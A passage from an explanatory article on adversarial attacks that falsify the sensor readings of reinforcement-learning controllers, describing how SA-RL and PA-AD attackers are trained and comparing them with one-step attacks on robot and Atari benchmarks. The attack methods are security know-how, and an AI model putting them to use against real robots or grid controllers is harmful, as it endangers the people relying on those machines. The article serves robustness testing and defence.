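and reward $\hat r=-r$. The false reading is the attacker's action. A reading outside the permitted box earns a large penalty, so the best policy never uses one. A policy that maximises the total of $-r$ minimises the victim's return, so the best policy for this process is a strongest attack on the victim. Its value equation is the worst-case equation that Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2020, with the signs reversed.

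The attacker can therefore use any method that could have trained the victim, and it does not need a formula for $p$ because it can learn from the outcomes it observes. The lemma requires a fixed victim whose actions depend only on the current reading. If the victim kept learning during the attack, the attacker would be learning in an environment that kept changing.

### SA-RL: learning the false reading

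The attack that Zhang and colleagues built on this lemma is now usually called SA-RL, where SA stands for "state-adversarial". It trains a neural network to produce the false reading directly, in a loop with five steps:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state $s_t$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta_t$, with one number for each reading. During training the attacker adds some randomness to this output, so that it tries out variations.
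2. The attacker adds $\Delta_t$ to $s_t$ and moves any reading that lies outside the permitted box to the nearest edge. In practice this replaces the penalty in the lemma.
3. The victim acts on the false reading, and the simulator returns the reward $r_t$ and the next true state.
4. The attacker stores the state, the perturbation, the reward $-r_t$ and the next state.
5. After a batch of steps, a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the attacker's network. The victim's weights stay as they are.

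The algorithm is often PPO, which also trained many of the victims. For each stored perturbation, PPO estimates an advantage $A_t$, meaning how much better things went for the attacker than its own critic had expected. It then makes perturbations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by minimising

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-c,1+c)\,A_t\big)\big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\nu_{\text{new}}(\Delta_t|s_t)}{\nu_{\text{old}}(\Delta_t|s_t)}.$$

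Here $\nu$ is the attacker's policy, and the threshold $c$ limits how much the attacker gains from changing its policy further on the same batch. The advantage includes later rewards earned while the attack continues, so in the two-state task the attacker would learn that sending the victim to state 2 is worthwhile, even though nothing bad happens in state 1.

SA-RL does not use the victim's weights or gradients, so Zhang and colleagues describe it as a black-box attack. However, the attacker must still see the true state at every step, replace the victim's reading of it, know the reward, and do all this for as long as training takes. Sun and colleagues trained their attackers for 2 million steps on Walker2d and 5 million on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. At 20 steps a second, 2 million steps would take about 28 hours on a physical machine. A tester with a simulator can easily arrange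 this access, but an outsider attacking someone else's robot probably could not.

### PA-AD: learning what the victim should do

Walker2d's controller sets the force at six joints, so an attacker who alters the 17 readings can only change those six forces. Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) to learn in this smaller space. Its *director* is a trained policy that decides how the victim's action should change. Its *actor*, which needs no training, searches at each step for a permitted reading that will produce that change.

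What the director outputs depends on the kind of victim. For a controller with continuous actions and no randomness, the director names a target action $\hat a$, and the actor looks for the reading that brings the victim closest to it:

$$\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \|\pi(\tilde s)-\hat a\|.$$

For a DQN, the director picks one action from the list, and the actor tries to make it the victim's highest-rated action. If the victim chooses at random from a finite list, the director outputs a direction $d$ with one number per action. The numbers sum to zero, since any probability that one action gains must come from the others. The actor then pushes the probabilities as far as the budget allows in that direction:

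$$\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \|\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)-\pi(\cdot|s)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(\cdot|\tilde s)-\pi(\cdot|s)\ \text{pointing along}\ d.$$

In the two-state task, each state has only two directions, towards A and away from it. The director therefore chooses only among the four plans in the table above, which excludes intermediate values such as $p_1=0.7$.

Ignoring intermediate values does not weaken the attack. Suppose the attacker changes the victim's action probabilities in one state along a straight line and leaves every other state alone. The victim's expected return then rises throughout, falls throughout, or stays constant. In the two-state task, for example, $J$ is linear in $p_1$ when $p_2$ is fixed. So if a partial change lowers the return, the largest possible change in the same direction lowers it at least as much. Sun and colleagues use this property to prove that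 at least one strongest attack always changes the probabilities as far as possible. They then prove that the best possible director, paired with an actor that solves its search exactly, is a strongest attack.

The training loop is the same as SA-RL's, except that the director's output replaces $\Delta_t$ and the actor turns it into a false reading before the victim acts. The actor needs gradients from the victim's network, which makes PA-AD a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights could use the gradients of a substitute controller. Sun and colleagues mentioned this option but did not test it, and their guarantee does not cover it.

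| | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| What the trained policy outputs | A change to every reading | A target action, or a direction for the action probabilities |
| Size of the output for Walker2d | 17 numbers | 6 numbers |
| Size of the output for Ant | 111 numbers | 8 numbers |
| Size of the output for an Atari game with four frames | 28,224 numbers | One of at most 18 actions, or at most 18 numbers |
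| How the attacker gets the false reading | Directly from the trained policy | By a gradient search at each step |
| Access to the victim | Its true inputs and its rewards | The same, plus its weights |

PA-AD also has an advantage over SA-RL at the start of training. Its actor strongly shifts the victim's actions from the first step, so an untrained director already does roughly what MaxDiff does, while an untrained SA-RL attacker does little more than add random noise. Sun and colleagues saw this advantage in the learning curves for Ant, averaged over ten random seeds.

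Sun and colleagues trained PA-AD faster than SA-RL on the same type of graphics card, but the percentage saving did not grow with the number of readings. Against the Walker2d controller, PA-AD took 1.46 hours and SA-RL took 1.92, a saving of 24%. Against Ant, the times were 3.76 and 4.88 hours, a saving of 23%, though this is the saving they emphasise.

Andam and colleagues found the opposite when they trained controllers and attackers in alternation on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. Training with PA-AD took 1.8 times as long as training with SA-RL. The whole difference arose during data collection from the simulator, when PA-AD has to compute its gradients. The experiments ran on ordinary processors, so which attack trains faster may depend mostly on the hardware and the code.

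### Variations from 2025 and 2026

SA-RL has to discover by trial and error how the victim responds to a false reading, even if the tester has the victim's weights and could calculate the response. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, derive a gradient that makes use of the weights without a director. They write the false reading as $s+\vartheta_s$, with a separate perturbation $\vartheta_s$ for each state, and show that

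$$\nabla_{\vartheta_s}V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[Q_{\text{att}}(s',a')\,\nabla_{\vartheta_{s'}}\log\pi(a'|s'+\vartheta_{s'})\,\mathbb{1}(s'=s)\Big].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions $(s',a')$ that occur during the attack, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ keeps only visits to the state $s$. $Q_{\text{att}}$ is the victim's expected return from an action if the attack continues. The gradient of $\log\pi$ measures how each reading affects the probability of each action, and the attacker uses the formula for gradient descent.

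The formula also shows how close heuristic and learned attacks are. MinQ and Robust SARSA likewise use a gradient through the victim's network, weighted by a critic. With $Q_{\text{att}}$ in place of their critic, a one-step search takes the whole episode into account. Li and colleagues derived the gradient to study how controllers can be trained against attackers. They tested finished controllers with SA-RL and PA-AD but not with an attack built on the new formula, so their results don't show whether such an attack would be stronger.

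Andam and colleagues (2026) try to do without a trained attacker altogether. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from episodes in which no attack took place. It first bounds how far a permitted false reading could move the victim's output. Then it assumes that the attacker makes each good action as unlikely as those bounds allow and each bad action as likely, and reweights the recorded episodes by

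$$\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{wc}}(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k|s_k)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the episodes and $\pi_{\text{wc}}$ gives the assumed probabilities under attack. An episode full of bad actions counts for more, since an attacker would make it more common. The product can become very large or shrink almost to zero over a long episode, so Andam and colleagues compute it over short stretches and increase the attack budget gradually during training.

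The estimate accounts for harm that builds up over many steps, but it is based on a short-sighted attacker. This attacker rates actions by the victim's ordinary advantage, which comes from episodes without an attack. In the two-state task, A in state 1 has an advantage of $8-7.2=0.8$, so the assumed attacker pushes the victim away from A. This gives an estimated return of −2, whereas the true worst case is −6. Advis may still be useful for training controllers, which is how Andam and colleagues use it. They measure the trained controllers' robustness with Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD.

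### An optimal objective and an imperfect attacker

SA-RL and PA-AD guarantee that the best possible solution to the attacker's objective is a strongest attack, but not that training will find it. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they apply their lemma to neural networks, and Sun and colleagues distinguish the optimal formulation from the approximate solution that training reaches.

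A trained attacker can fall far short of the worst case. Li and colleagues attacked an ordinary controller for Hopper, the one-legged robot. SA-RL reduced its average return to 79, while PA-AD reduced it only to 823. Perfect attackers of both kinds would produce the same return, so this PA-AD attacker missed the worst case by more than 700 points. Robust SARSA, which has no guarantee of finding the worst case, did slightly more damage than PA-AD, reducing the return to 756.

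Some of PA-AD's losses come from its actor. For victims that choose actions at random, the actor's search is difficult to solve exactly, so Sun and colleagues replace the strict condition on the direction with a bonus for aligning with $d$. The actor maximises the size of the change plus $\lambda$ times the cosine similarity between the change and $d$. They tried seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 on four tasks and found little difference in attack strength.

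Sun and colleagues also let the actor take a single FGSM step against ordinary controllers, which limits the perturbations it can produce. With Walker2d's 17 readings, such a step has $2^{17}=131{,}072$ possible results, one for each combination of signs. But the gradient depends on the director's target through only six numbers, one for each joint, which can generate at most 13,770 of those combinations. Roughly nine tenths are therefore out of reach whichever target the director names. Taking more steps removes the restriction but requires more computation. Sun and colleagues used 30 steps against Atari controllers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

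Even with a perfect actor, training can settle on a mediocre attack. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary policy-gradient training is only guaranteed to approach a stationary policy, one that no small change would improve. Training an attacker against a fixed victim is ordinary policy-gradient training, so the same limit applies. They also prove a convergence result for training a controller against attackers, but they assume that each attacker is already close to the strongest one.

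A small change to the two-state task produces such a dead end. Suppose the attacker can shift $p_1$ by up to 0.8, which is enough to keep the victim out of state 2 entirely. If the attacker's early experiments push the victim towards B, the return falls from 7.2 to 4. But the victim then never reaches state 2, so the attacker cannot learn what it could do there. As long as $p_2$ is above 0.7, letting the victim into state 2 a little more often would raise the return, so training stays at 4 although a return of −6 is possible. A tester who saw only that the attack had removed 44% of the return might well think it was strong.

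### Where training breaks down

An attack can be hard to learn even when the task is small. Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN that drives an underpowered car up a hill, a task whose state has only two numbers. With the same number of training steps, SA-RL reduced the return to −128 and PA-AD reduced it to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the task's sparse rewards, which give the attacker little feedback until it changes whether or when the car reaches the top. They say this affects SA-RL more because it has more possibilities to try than PA-AD, which considers only the largest changes. On the pole-balancing task, where the rewards are more informative, both attacks converged to the same return.

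Images make SA-RL's exploration problem much worse. The attacker learns by making random changes to its output, but random changes to 28,224 pixels mostly cancel out, as they do in a random-noise attack. Nearly all early attempts therefore look equally harmless, and one reward per step gives the attacker very little information about which pixels to alter. SA-RL did poorly in Sun and colleagues' Atari tests even after 5 million frames of training against DQNs and 10 million against another type of controller. Sun and colleagues mention an alternative by Russo and Proutiere, who first reduce each image to a few features and then train the attacker on those, but choosing suitable features takes knowledge of the task.

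Learned attacks are also sensitive to their training settings, which include the learning rates of the attacker's policy and critic, PPO's threshold $c$, and a bonus for varied behaviour. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations for each attack on Walker2d. With most of them, the victim still earned a return between 4,000 and 4,500 under SA-RL, compared with 4,472 without an attack. PA-AD brought the return below 2,000 with about a fifth of the combinations.

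The lemma behind both attacks does not apply as it stands to victims with memory. Some controllers use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a list of numbers $m_t$ from one step to the next. The victim's action then depends on $m_t$ as well as on the present reading. A false reading changes $m_t$, so it can have effects long after the attacker has stopped. The lemma holds again if the attacker's state is the pair $(s_t,m_t)$, but an attacker who sees only $s_t$ is missing part of the state and may need a memory of its own to attack as well as possible. In their 2020 analysis, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker without memory and left other attackers to future work.

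Researchers also recommend memory as a defence. Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that LSTM controllers resisted attack better than controllers without memory. For their grid of traps, they also computed a policy that used its past observations to cope with the attacker. But that policy was a response to one particular attacker, and a new attacker trained against it might do more harm. To measure how much memory helps, a tester should let the attacker see $m_t$ or give it a memory too. Otherwise, a high return may only mean that the attacker lacked information.

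## What the two kinds of attack found on the same benchmark controllers

Several groups have run one-step attacks and learned attacks on the same controllers, and their results differ on which attack does the most harm. Most of the tests use four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator, each with a standard attack budget that later papers adopted from Zhang and colleagues.

| Task | Robot | Readings | Motors | Usual budget ε |
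|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg | 11 | 3 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | Two legs | 17 | 6 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | Running animal | 17 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Ant | Four legs | 111 | 8 | 0.15 |

The budgets are a convention, which Andam and colleagues write in their paper on regularization that they keep so that results stay comparable with earlier work. That is sensible, but an engineer can't infer from the budgets whether a real joint sensor's errors are that large. All four tasks reward forward motion and penalize effort, so a robot that goes backwards or thrashes about can finish with a negative return.

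### Ordinary robot controllers

Sun and colleagues made the best-known case for learned attacks. They attacked controllers trained with PPO and without any defence, and averaged the return over 50 episodes.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MaxDiff | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
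| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both learned attacks did more damage than every one-step attack on all four robots. The spread was widest on Ant, where a tester who used only MaxDiff would report that the controller keeps 31% of its return, and one who used only Robust SARSA would report 5%. PA-AD pushed the return down to −2,580. A loss that large has to build up over many steps, so the attacker must keep the robot moving badly for a long time rather than make it fail early. One would expect this kind of harm from an attack that plans ahead.

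The table also gives a rough idea of how much a critic and planning each strengthen an attack. Robust SARSA improves on MaxDiff by using a critic to estimate future return, and the learned attacks improve on Robust SARSA by planning for the attack to continue. On Walker2d, the critic lowered the return by 1,533 and planning lowered it by a further 532. The corresponding reductions were 1,347 and 1,149 on HalfCheetah, and 616 and 634 on Hopper. Ant was the only task where planning lowered the return much more than the critic did, by 2,848 against 1,491.

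PA-AD was not always the stronger of the two learned attacks, although the paper's abstract claims that it "universally outperforms" earlier methods. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL did about 300 points more damage. The difference is more than five times its standard error, so chance in the test episodes is unlikely to explain it. PA-AD did less damage there even though it can use the victim's weights and SA-RL cannot.

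### Hardened controllers and a changed verdict

Sun and colleagues then attacked controllers trained with defences. SA-PPO penalises the controller for changing its output when the input changes slightly. ATLA-PPO alternates between training the controller and training an SA-RL attacker, and the version in this test also had a memory and the same output penalty as SA-PPO. PA-ATLA-PPO, their own method, alternates between training the controller and training a PA-AD attacker.

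| Task | Controller | No attack | MaxDiff | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA-PPO | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA-PPO | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
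| Walker2d | PA-ATLA-PPO | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA-PPO | 6,157 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA-PPO | 6,289 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

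On Ant, whether ATLA-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO look equally robust depends on the attack. Under Robust SARSA, ATLA-PPO kept a return of 4,136 and PA-ATLA-PPO kept 4,124, a gap that chance could easily produce. Their returns under SA-RL were also close. Under PA-AD, ATLA-PPO fell to 220 and PA-ATLA-PPO to 2,986. A tester who ran every attack in the table except PA-AD would have called the two controllers equally robust, although ATLA-PPO can lose 96% of its return.

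On Hopper, the ranking of ATLA-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO depends on the attack. Under SA-RL, ATLA-PPO scores 1,772 and PA-ATLA-PPO scores 1,529. Under PA-AD, ATLA-PPO scores only 1,232, while PA-ATLA-PPO scores 2,521. The fair comparison is between each controller's lowest score, 1,232 for ATLA-PPO and 1,529 for PA-ATLA-PPO. PA-ATLA-PPO is still ahead, but by much less than under PA-AD alone.

Training against an attack seems to make a controller look good in tests with that attack. SA-RL did more harm than PA-AD to only one of the twelve controllers, and that controller had trained against PA-AD. Robust SARSA did more harm than SA-RL to only two, and both had trained against SA-RL. One of these gaps, on HalfCheetah, is small enough to be due to chance. Still, the pattern is a reason to distrust the figure of 2,986 for PA-ATLA-PPO on Ant, because PA-AD is the attack this controller trained against.

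Sun and colleagues rank the controllers by their average return across five attacks. On Ant, ATLA-PPO averages 3,745 even though the strongest attack cuts its return to 220. The average stays high because random noise and MaxDiff hardly affect this controller.

### Atari games

Sun and colleagues attacked 13 controllers that play Atari games from screen images. Seven were DQNs, and six were trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C). Pixel brightness was scaled from 0 to 1, and the attack budgets ranged from 0.0002 to 0.005. The table gives the lowest return among MinBest, MinBest with momentum, MinQ and MaxDiff, and each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes. MinQ can't be used against the A2C controllers because their critic estimates only $V(s)$. Korkmaz's momentum version of MinBest carries part of each gradient step over into the next.

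| Victim | Game | No attack | Random noise | Strongest one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Boxing | 96 | 95 | 52 (momentum) | 94 | 19 |
| DQN | Pong | 21 | 21 | −14 (momentum) | 20 | −21 |
| DQN | RoadRunner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 (MinQ) | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN | Freeway | 34 | 34 | 12 (MinBest) | 34 | 9 |
| DQN | Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 (momentum) | 8,152 | 2,304 |
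| DQN | Alien | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 (momentum) | 1,693 | 256 |
| DQN | Tutankham | 227 | 221 | 26 (momentum) | 202 | 0 |
| A2C | Breakout | 356 | 355 | 74 (momentum) | 353 | 44 |
| A2C | Seaquest | 1,752 | 1,752 | 46 (MaxDiff) | 1,752 | 4 |
| A2C | Pong | 20 | 20 | −11 (momentum) | 20 | −13 |
| A2C | Alien | 1,615 | 1,629 | 940 (momentum) | 1,661 | 507 |
| A2C | Tutankham | 258 | 260 | 134 (momentum) | 260 | 71 |
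| A2C | RoadRunner | 34,367 | 35,851 | 5,410 (momentum) | 36,550 | 2,773 |

Here one learned attack, PA-AD, was the strongest and the other, SA-RL, the weakest. Against the DQN that plays Pong, SA-RL left the score at 20, while the heuristic MinBest cut it to −10 and PA-AD to −21. SA-RL did less harm than MinBest in all thirteen tests and had about the same effect as random noise, because it has to learn a change for every pixel. A tester who used only SA-RL, assuming that any learned attack is stronger than any heuristic one, would have judged all thirteen controllers robust.

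PA-AD had the lowest average score in every test, though the momentum version of MinBest effectively matched it on the Seaquest DQN. On three DQNs, PA-AD reached the lowest score the game allows, which is −21 in Pong and 0 in RoadRunner and Tutankham. It therefore found the exact worst case for these DQNs.

### A larger test with a different winner

In their 2026 paper on Advis, Andam and colleagues tested 18 controllers, one for each combination of six defences and three robots. SA-Reg is the output penalty used in SA-PPO. SA-ATLA alternates between training the controller and training an SA-RL attacker, and PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker. Radial trains on computed bounds for how far a false reading can move the controller's output. WocaR-RL trains an extra critic to estimate the return under attack, while Advis estimates it by reweighting recorded episodes. For each controller,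 the team trained hundreds of attackers of each type, and the table gives the return under the most damaging one.

| Task | Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SA-Reg | 4,903 | **3,796** | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| HalfCheetah | Radial | 4,054 | **4,028** | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | **343** | 447 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | **1,934** | 2,115 |
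| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | **−89** | 51 |
| HalfCheetah | Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | **4,111** |
| Hopper | SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,363 | **1,129** | 1,141 |
| Hopper | Radial | 3,487 | **859** | 888 | 937 |
| Hopper | SA-ATLA | 3,261 | **869** | 1,452 | 896 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,106 | **615** | 772 | 856 |
| Hopper | WocaR-RL | 3,317 | **596** | 761 | 727 |
| Hopper | Advis | 2,600 | 1,613 | **1,569** | 1,642 |
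| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | **401** | 591 |
| Walker2d | Radial | 3,114 | **543** | 792 | 824 |
| Walker2d | SA-ATLA | 6,132 | **222** | 379 | 418 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | **1,624** | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | **185** | 257 | 284 |
| Walker2d | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | **2,155** | 3,620 |

Robust SARSA gave the lowest return for 10 of the 18 controllers, SA-RL for 7 and PA-AD for 1. Robust SARSA also used the fewest attackers, with 432 per controller compared with 600 for SA-RL and 1,296 for PA-AD.

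Robust SARSA was less dominant than its ten wins suggest. In nine of them, one of the learned attacks came within 250 points, and in two of those nine the gap was about 5 points or less. Learned attacks won eight times, five of them by more than 400 points.

The tenth win, however, changed the ranking on Walker2d. The PA-ATLA controller kept a return of 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,737 under PA-AD, but only 1,624 under Robust SARSA. A tester using only the two learned attacks would have ranked PA-ATLA first, with a lowest return of 3,737 against 2,155 for Advis. Adding Robust SARSA puts Advis first. The reverse happened on Ant, where adding a learned attack exposed a weakness that Robust SARSA had not revealed.

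Rankings also depend on the perturbation budget ε. Under the Robust SARSA attack on Walker2d, SA-Reg outscores Radial 803 to 543 at ε = 0.05 but trails it 107 to 476 at ε = 0.1.

Andam and colleagues' paper on regularization includes nine of these controllers and fifteen new ones, most of which combine the SA-Reg penalty with another defence or adjust its weight during training. Robust SARSA was the strongest attack against seven of the new controllers, SA-RL against five and PA-AD against three. Where Robust SARSA was strongest, its margin was always less than 70 points, whereas the learned attacks had margins of about 950 to 1,060 points in three cases. Two of the new Walker2d controllers had nearly equal returns under Robust SARSA, 4,858 and 4,849, but their lowest returns under any of the three attacks were 3,866 and 4,644.

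Across the 33 different controllers in the two papers, leaving out both learned attacks would have raised the lowest return found by up to 1,064 points, and leaving out Robust SARSA would have raised it by up to 2,113.

### What changed between the two studies

The controllers and the measurements both changed between the two sets of results, so the apparent trend of Robust SARSA overtaking the learned attacks may not be real. Andam and colleagues trained new controllers with new code on newer versions of the MuJoCo tasks. They report that earlier programs had an error in the search that computes the SA-Reg penalty. Early in training, the search took such small steps that it barely left the true reading, where the gradient is zero. Later programs reused this code and inherited the error. The published code for Radial also optimised a different objective from the one in its paper. Two controllers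 with the same label may therefore have been trained quite differently.

They also tested each defence on its own, whereas the ATLA-PPO controller of Sun and colleagues combined it with a memory and the SA-Reg penalty. Adding that penalty raised the lowest return of Radial on Walker2d from 543 to 3,977, and that of WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah from −89 to 4,397. A weak result for SA-ATLA or PA-ATLA in the 2026 table is therefore little evidence of how the version with the penalty would perform.

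Andam and colleagues also used more attackers. They trained 2,328 per controller and say that earlier work typically used 30 to about 200. The minimum over more attempts tends to be lower, even if the controllers are equally robust.

The papers also report different averages. Sun and colleagues use the ordinary mean, while Andam and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For WocaR-RL on Walker2d, the interquartile mean under Robust SARSA is 185, with a standard deviation of 1,907. If one episode in ten escaped the attack and earned the full 6,403 while the others earned 185, the standard deviation would be 1,865, close to the reported one. The ordinary mean would be about 807, but the interquartile mean would still be 185. The theory defines the worst-case return as a mean over all episodes, so the interquartile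 mean can fall below it.

There is also some doubt about the Advis paper's version of PA-AD. In the main text, the actor steers the victim towards the director's target action, as in the original attack, but a formula in the appendix leaves the target out. If the code also left it out, the director would have no influence and its training settings would not matter. The attack's strength varied a great deal with those settings, so the error is probably only in the formula.

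Finally, the 2026 tables leave out the cases in which planning had helped most. They contain no ordinary controllers and no results for Ant.

### The same attacks trained with two algorithms

In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of attack on 40 controllers, ten for each of the four robots. They trained both SA-RL and PA-AD once with PPO and once with soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO discards each batch of experience after learning from it, while SAC stores and reuses its experience and rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. Half of the victims were trained with PPO and half with SAC. The attack that uses the victim's own critic is MinQ for the SAC victims and the version that uses only $V(s)$ for the PPO victims.

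A learned attack gave the lowest return for 31 of the 40 controllers, MinQ for 7 and Robust SARSA for 2. Small gaps between scores call for some caution, because each score averages only twenty episodes and the table reports the lowest score after tuning the learned attackers.

| Task | Controller | No attack | MaxDiff | Own critic | Robust SARSA | SA-RL (PPO) | SA-RL (SAC) | PA-AD (PPO) | PA-AD (SAC) |
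|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO with output penalty | 3,617 | 3,236 | 3,559 | 3,514 | 1,528 | 3,686 | 2,188 | 3,278 |
| Hopper | WocaR-PPO | 3,689 | 2,701 | 3,688 | 1,575 | 1,615 | 2,477 | 3,039 | 2,786 |
| Walker2d | PPO with output penalty | 4,323 | 4,305 | 4,162 | 4,097 | 4,101 | 293 | 3,967 | 281 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary SAC | 5,866 | 4,288 | 3,550 | 2,732 | 1,911 | 2,143 | 3,252 | 337 |
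| HalfCheetah | Ordinary SAC | 10,985 | 3,288 | 3,424 | 4,215 | 936 | −51 | 1,171 | 1,757 |
| Ant | Ordinary PPO | 5,628 | 2,968 | 3,813 | 1,975 | 511 | 588 | 143 | −404 |

The algorithm that trains the attacker can matter more than the choice between a one-step and a learned attack. Against PPO-trained attackers, the Walker2d controller with an output penalty kept a return of at least 3,967, about 92% of its return without an attack, and Robust SARSA did about as little harm. SAC-trained attackers cut its return to below 300. On Hopper, by contrast, SAC-trained SA-RL did no damage to the controller with an output penalty, while PPO-trained SA-RL cut its return by more than half. Learned attacks produced the lowest return in 31 cases, 20 with SAC-trained attackers and 11 with PPO-trained ones, so a tester who used only one algorithm would have missed many of these results.

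Nakanishi and colleagues also tested versions of the two kinds of alternating training, so we can check whether rankings hold across studies. The table gives the lowest return each study found for ATLA, then for PA-ATLA.

| Task | Sun and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,232 / 1,529 | 1,806 / 1,020 | 869 / 615 |
| Walker2d | 1,224 / 2,248 | 2,359 / 1,625 | 222 / 1,624 |
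| HalfCheetah | 2,576 / 3,840 | 3,504 / 3,235 | 343 / 1,934 |
| Ant | 220 / 2,986 | 2,408 / 2,700 | Not tested |

PA-ATLA is ahead on all four robots in the first study but on only one in the second. On Ant, ATLA scored 220 against PA-ATLA's 2,986 in the first study, and 2,408 against 2,700 in the second. The ATLA controller in the first study may have been unusually fragile, or the attackers in the second may have failed to find the same weakness. The first study's Ant result still shows that Robust SARSA can miss a nearly total collapse, but it is much weaker evidence that PA-ATLA generally produces more robust controllers than ATLA.

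### When planning helped

A clear win for Robust SARSA shows that the learned attackers fell short of the worst case, unless the win is due to chance or the effect of the interquartile mean. A perfectly trained attacker would reach the worst case, so such a win doesn't show that planning is useless.

Planning helped against every ordinary controller in these studies. The tables of Sun and colleagues and of Nakanishi and colleagues cover twelve ordinary robot controllers, and a learned attack gave the lowest return for all twelve. The same was true of the ordinary Hopper controller that Li and colleagues attacked. For the four PPO controllers in the Nakanishi study, the best learned attack left the return lower than Robust SARSA did, by 489 points on Hopper, 1,600 on Walker2d, 2,379 on Ant and 4,576 on HalfCheetah.

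The results against hardened controllers are mixed, and the two-state task from the previous section suggests why. In that task, planning helped only if the attacker could shift the victim's later choice far enough. A well-hardened controller barely changes its output within the budget, so an attacker has little influence to exploit by planning. For example, the Radial controller for HalfCheetah earned 4,054 without attack and between 4,028 and 4,037 under all three attacks. Robust SARSA is enough in such a case, but a tester cannot know this beforehand. The ATLA-PPO controller for Ant was also hardened, but Robust SARSA did not reveal its collapse.

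Some of the narrow results in 2026 may also arise because Andam and colleagues trained all of their SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with PPO. In the tests by Nakanishi and colleagues on Walker2d, PPO-trained attackers beat Robust SARSA by only 179 points against ordinary PPO, 130 against PPO with an output penalty, and 141 against ATLA-PPO. SAC-trained attackers beat it by 1,600, 3,816 and 1,066 points against the same three controllers. Nobody has yet run SAC-trained attackers on the 2026 controllers, and doing so might push those controllers' lowest returns down further.

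A one-step attack can also do very well if the critic it uses already accounts for the attack continuing. Nakanishi and colleagues developed VALT, a training method in which the controller's critic learns its values while a simulated attacker is active. One version, VALT-EPS, earned 6,027 on HalfCheetah without attack. Robust SARSA cut its return to 5,834 and the best of the four learned attackers cut it to 5,216, but MinQ with the controller's own critic cut it to 4,647. The ordinary SAC controller's critic for HalfCheetah learned from accurate readings, and there MinQ cut the return only to 3,424, while SA-RL cut it to −51. MinQ's search was the same in both cases, so the critic's training is the most likely reason for the difference.

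## Learned attacks on robot and power-grid controllers

Engineers usually test a controller for a real machine by disturbing the machine itself, for example by pushing a robot, simulating gusts around a drone or disconnecting a power line. These disturbances normally follow a simple rule, often a random one, so they are heuristic attacks by the definition used here, though few engineers would call them attacks. The two most detailed comparisons with trained attackers date from 2021 and 2024, and their figures describe controllers of that time.

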